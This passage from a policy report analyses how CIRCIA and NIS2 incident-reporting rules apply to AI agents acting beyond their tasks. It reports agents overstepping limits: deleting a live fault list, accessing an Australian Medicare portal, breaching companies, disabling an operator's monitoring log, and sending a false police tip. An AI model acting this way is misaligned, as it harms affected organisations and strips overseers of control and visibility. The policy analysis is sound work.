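Unauthorised access alone can meet only the fourth threshold, which requires a compromised supplier. CISA gives the example of an employee who obtains an administrator's access through a gap in the company's own controls. No supplier was compromised, so the company would have to report this only if it also led to one of the first three results. Much the same applies to an agent that browses files because its operator gave it too broad an account. CISA would usually treat an outsider's persistent access as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and even brief access to something as valuable as privileged credentials could qualify.

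The duty to report falls on the organisation that experiences the incident. If a laboratory's agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital may have to report to CISA, but the laboratory does not have to unless its own systems are affected too.

### The rule is not yet in force

Congress required CISA to issue a final rule by October 2025, 18 months after the April 2024 proposal. CISA missed that deadline and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk reports that the review was still pending on 11 November. Nobody has to report anything under CIRCIA yet. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

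The final thresholds may differ from the proposed ones. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), and many commenters wanted lighter duties and clearer definitions. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, suggest that public meetings in June offered hints of how CISA might respond. CISA reads the law as allowing it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them below the minimum Congress set. The final rule is therefore more likely to leave out some agent-caused incidents than to add new ones.

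On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents. Most reports are voluntary for private companies. Those filling in the form indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or insider threats. If a company's AI agent exceeded its task, the closest category would probably be "insider threats", although CISA's definition of an insider covers only people.

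### Article 23 of NIS2

The European Union's NIS2 directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. Article 23, as adopted in 2022, requires them to report "significant" incidents. An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, the organisation severe operational disruption of its services or financial loss. It is also significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, considerable material or non-material damage to other people or organisations.

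The organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must say whether the organisation suspects unlawful or malicious acts, but the organisation has to send it even if it suspects none.

For cloud providers and some other digital businesses, a European Commission regulation of October 2024 turned these phrases into more precise criteria. For example, an incident is significant if it makes a cloud service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if it causes a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A few of the criteria depend on malice. One applies when access to a system is unauthorised, "suspectedly malicious" and capable of causing severe disruption. If a cloud provider's own AI agent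 accessed something it should not have, the incident would not meet that criterion, though it might meet another.

### One outage under both laws

Suppose an electricity company covered by both laws tells an agent to archive old repair records. The agent's account can delete records, and the agent deletes the live list of faults. For nine hours the company can't send its repair crews to the right streets.

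When the list disappears, the company does not know whether a thief, a software fault or its own agent is responsible. If it reasonably believes that the cause may have been something without lawful authority, the proposed CIRCIA rule gives it 72 hours to report. By the second day, its engineers have read the agent's logs and know that the agent deleted the list. Whether the company must still report depends on what "lawful authority" means. The agent had authority under the access reading, because its account could delete records, so there is nothing to report. Under the act reading it did not, because nobody had approved the deletion, and the company must tell CISA.

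Under the access reading, a company with good logs could find the cause within 72 hours and avoid having to report, while one with poor logs would have to report the same outage. CISA is very unlikely to have intended this. It encourages companies that are unsure about a threshold to report anyway or to call and ask.

Article 23 of NIS2 doesn't mention authority, so this complication doesn't arise there. The company would have to send its early warning within a day if the disruption was severe, and nine hours without organised repairs would probably count as severe.

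| | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | NIS2, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Must there be an attacker? | No | No |
| Does the agent's authority matter? | Yes, once the company is certain of the cause | No |
| Is a nine-hour outage serious enough? | Probably, as an extended loss of availability and a disruption of service | Probably, as a severe disruption |
| Is a ten-minute outage serious enough? | Probably not | Only if it was capable of causing severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others |
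| What if a safeguard blocks the deletion? | No report, because there was no actual impact | No compulsory report, because this is a near miss |
| First deadline | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Who receives the report? | CISA | The national authority or response team and, where appropriate, the company's customers |

The answers are interpretations of the two texts. National laws implementing NIS2 may add detail, and the final CIRCIA rule could change any entry in the CIRCIA column.

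### What "significant" means in the October definition

CIRCIA and NIS2 apply "significant" mainly to an incident's results, whereas NIST, NSA and CISA apply it to actions, since a control incident requires "significant uninstructed actions". The agencies advise developers to use severity scoring when they prepare for incidents, according to the National Law Review. There is no official scale, so each developer has to choose its own.

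Suppose the purchasing agent that ordered four hundred chairs had instead been sent to compare pens, and had ordered one box. The cost would be trivial, but only because the operator had asked about pens, and the agent would have ignored the same instruction. A developer that wants to know whether its agents respect their limits would learn as much from the pens as from the chairs. However, if every ignored instruction counted as "significant", the word would no longer separate serious events from minor ones.

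Cost is also a poor guide when an agent switches off the log that its operator uses to follow its actions. This causes no immediate loss, but people may not notice what the agent does next. A useful scale would therefore have to account for damage to human oversight as well as harm. CISA's reasoning about CIRCIA offers a partial model, in which a few minutes' access to a highly valuable account can be more serious than long access to something unimportant.

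Until the agencies publish a scale, a developer that does not want to record control incidents can set a high threshold for how serious an event must be. An operator can avoid the policy test in a similar way, by keeping its rules loose.

### Whether near-misses should count

CISA's list of events that companies would probably not have to report under CIRCIA includes a blocked phishing message, a failed login and malicious software that an antivirus program has quarantined. CISA conceded that there were "good policy rationales" both for including and for excluding events that could have had an impact but didn't, but concluded that Congress had required an actual impact. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily.

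The case for counting near-misses is stronger with agents than with phishing. Everyone knows that criminals send phishing messages, so CISA learns little from one more blocked message. When a safeguard stops an agent from emptying a database, the event may be the first evidence that this model behaves this way, and other companies may be running the same model without that safeguard. The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar wants companies that use agents to publish their near-misses as well. He argues that a laboratory can see what its agent sent, but only the company that owns the receiving system can see what the request did there.

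The main argument against including near-misses is that there could be too many of them. An agent often works by trying something, reading the error message and trying something else. If it requests a file it isn't allowed to open and the system refuses, a control has worked as intended. But a strict reader of the October definition of a near-miss could find a foreseeable risk of a control incident in thousands of these refusals a day. The definition also treats agents stopped by a safeguard the same as agents stopped only by luck, such as the purchasing agent whose order failed for lack of credit. Developers should worry more about the second kind, because the same action may succeed next time.

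A company's lawyers would also advise against reporting a near-miss if the report could expose the company to an investigation. US law partly addresses this concern by applying the same section on information protection to voluntary CIRCIA reports as to compulsory ones. On balance, the present arrangement of requiring reports of serious results and leaving near-miss reports voluntary seems sensible. Its weakness is that a company has less reason to volunteer a near-miss if it is embarrassing.

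### Thirty incidents, eighty incidents or 65%

The same executive counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by four laboratories, but puts the total of laboratory reports and documented instances at "most likely over 80". He gives no list or criteria for the higher figure, so nobody can check it.

One possible reason for the gap is that an account and an instance are different units. For example, someone could count the UK AI Security Institute's exercise as one published exercise, as ten runs in which agents took unauthorised actions, or as 19 unauthorised actions. Someone who counted only events that caused harm would probably count zero. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face in July was one intrusion, but about 700 agents took part.

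The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 professionals, and 65% said they had experienced an agent security incident. The figure counts respondents, so an organisation with one incident counts the same as one with fifty, and two respondents from the same employer could be describing the same event. A "security incident" may also be an attack on an agent, such as a prompt injection, which the October definition excludes. Unless a questionnaire defines the term, respondents use their own organisation's definition.

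The laboratory count and the survey therefore can't confirm or contradict each other. The count covers training and evaluation at four companies, and includes only what those companies chose to publish. The survey covers what security staff elsewhere have experienced, mostly with agents in ordinary use. Together they make it hard to argue that agent incidents are rare, but neither can show whether such incidents are becoming more common. Somebody would have to apply one definition and one unit of counting for several years to find out.

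### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the portal. OpenAI told the Australian government about the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

No law appears to have obliged OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. CIRCIA is not in force, and even if it were, it would bind the organisation that experienced the incident. California's law on critical safety incidents would apply only if the access had involved injury, a catastrophe or a certain kind of deception. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to notify affected parties, but this advice is voluntary, and they published it five weeks after OpenAI had notified those affected. Entering a computer without permission can be a crime, but criminal law does not generally require people to report themselves.

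Australia's Privacy Act 1988 requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the people affected and the Information Commissioner if unauthorised access is likely to cause serious harm, even if nobody acted maliciously. Whether Services Australia had this duty depends on what the agent reached. The duty may well have applied if the agent saw patients' claims, but not if it saw only pages with no personal information. An organisation that suspects such a breach generally has 30 days to assess it. Government security policy may also have required internal reports.

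All these duties begin only when an organisation knows about the event. If Services Australia had not noticed the access on its own, its 30-day period could not have begun until 10 September. Any legal duty lay with the organisation that knew least, and the one that held the agent's logs had no clear duty.

A notification deadline might not have closed all of OpenAI's 84-day gap between access and notification, because a developer may itself discover such an action late. According to TechRadar, the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A rule like CIRCIA's, which gives 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, would not have shortened the weeks before anyone looked.

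Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The Mitiga executive says organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia would have had six days left to save its records from 18 June, and the three companies in the Google case would have had none.

### What affected third parties can expect

The Mitiga executive complains that because the October practices address developers, affected third parties have to work out for themselves what to do. He offers ten recommendations. He says an affected organisation should keep its logs where agents can't alter them, and cancel the access tokens an agent has used, because a developer can revoke only the credentials it controls. It should also search for anything the agent left behind, such as new connected applications or notes for other agents. Much of this advice concerns work that security companies like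 Mitiga sell.

The complaint is partly unfair. Under Practice 8.1, as he acknowledges, developers should notify affected parties. According to the National Law Review, these include third parties whose systems an agent exploited on its way to another target, and developers should share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's responders. An organisation that finds an intruder can also follow SP 800-61, whether the intruder is a person or an agent.

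But the affected party faces some new problems. It may not know that the intruder was an agent, which company ran it, or whom to ask for the transcripts. In a readiness checklist, SANS, which trains security staff, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach by a supplier's internal test, including "who to call, what to request, and what you owe customers". This only applies when the agent belongs to a supplier, and Philadelphia's police had no contract with Anthropic under which they could have asked for anything.

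The practice on notification also refers to parties whose systems an agent "compromised or exploited", according to the National Law Review's summary. That wording fits Hugging Face well, but the furniture supplier's ordering system worked perfectly, so a developer could follow the practice fully and never tell the supplier why it had received the order.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People arguing about notification often confuse three activities that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, tried to separate at NIST's May workshop. The Forum's slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish them by purpose, timing and direction.

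Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others to learn from one another and prevent incidents. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority within a set time after a qualifying incident, and it usually goes one way, from industry to government. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and it involves the affected parties.

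Under this scheme, telling Services Australia about its portal is part of response. If a law required OpenAI to report to a US regulator within 72 hours, OpenAI could comply fully without anyone telling Services Australia. The Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

It also warns governments against designing sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident and against setting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Accidental triggers are a real concern for near-misses, since a developer will not describe one to its competitors if doing so starts a legal deadline. The Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them. CIRCIA and NIS2 both deal with short deadlines by accepting an early, incomplete report and asking for more later.

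The Forum runs its own information-sharing scheme and takes no part in compulsory reporting. The scheme covers weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that exceeds its task without an attacker's involvement does not clearly fit any of these categories, unless developers treat the behaviour as a weakness in the model.

A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, including some of the same companies, to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill was still before Congress when The Vanguard USA reported on it, after the October practices came out. If it passes, its reach will depend on how it defines "security incident". A definition like CIRCIA's would exclude cases where an agent only broke its operator's rules, but one that followed the October text would include the significant ones. A report made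 only to the Pentagon would not have informed Services Australia either.
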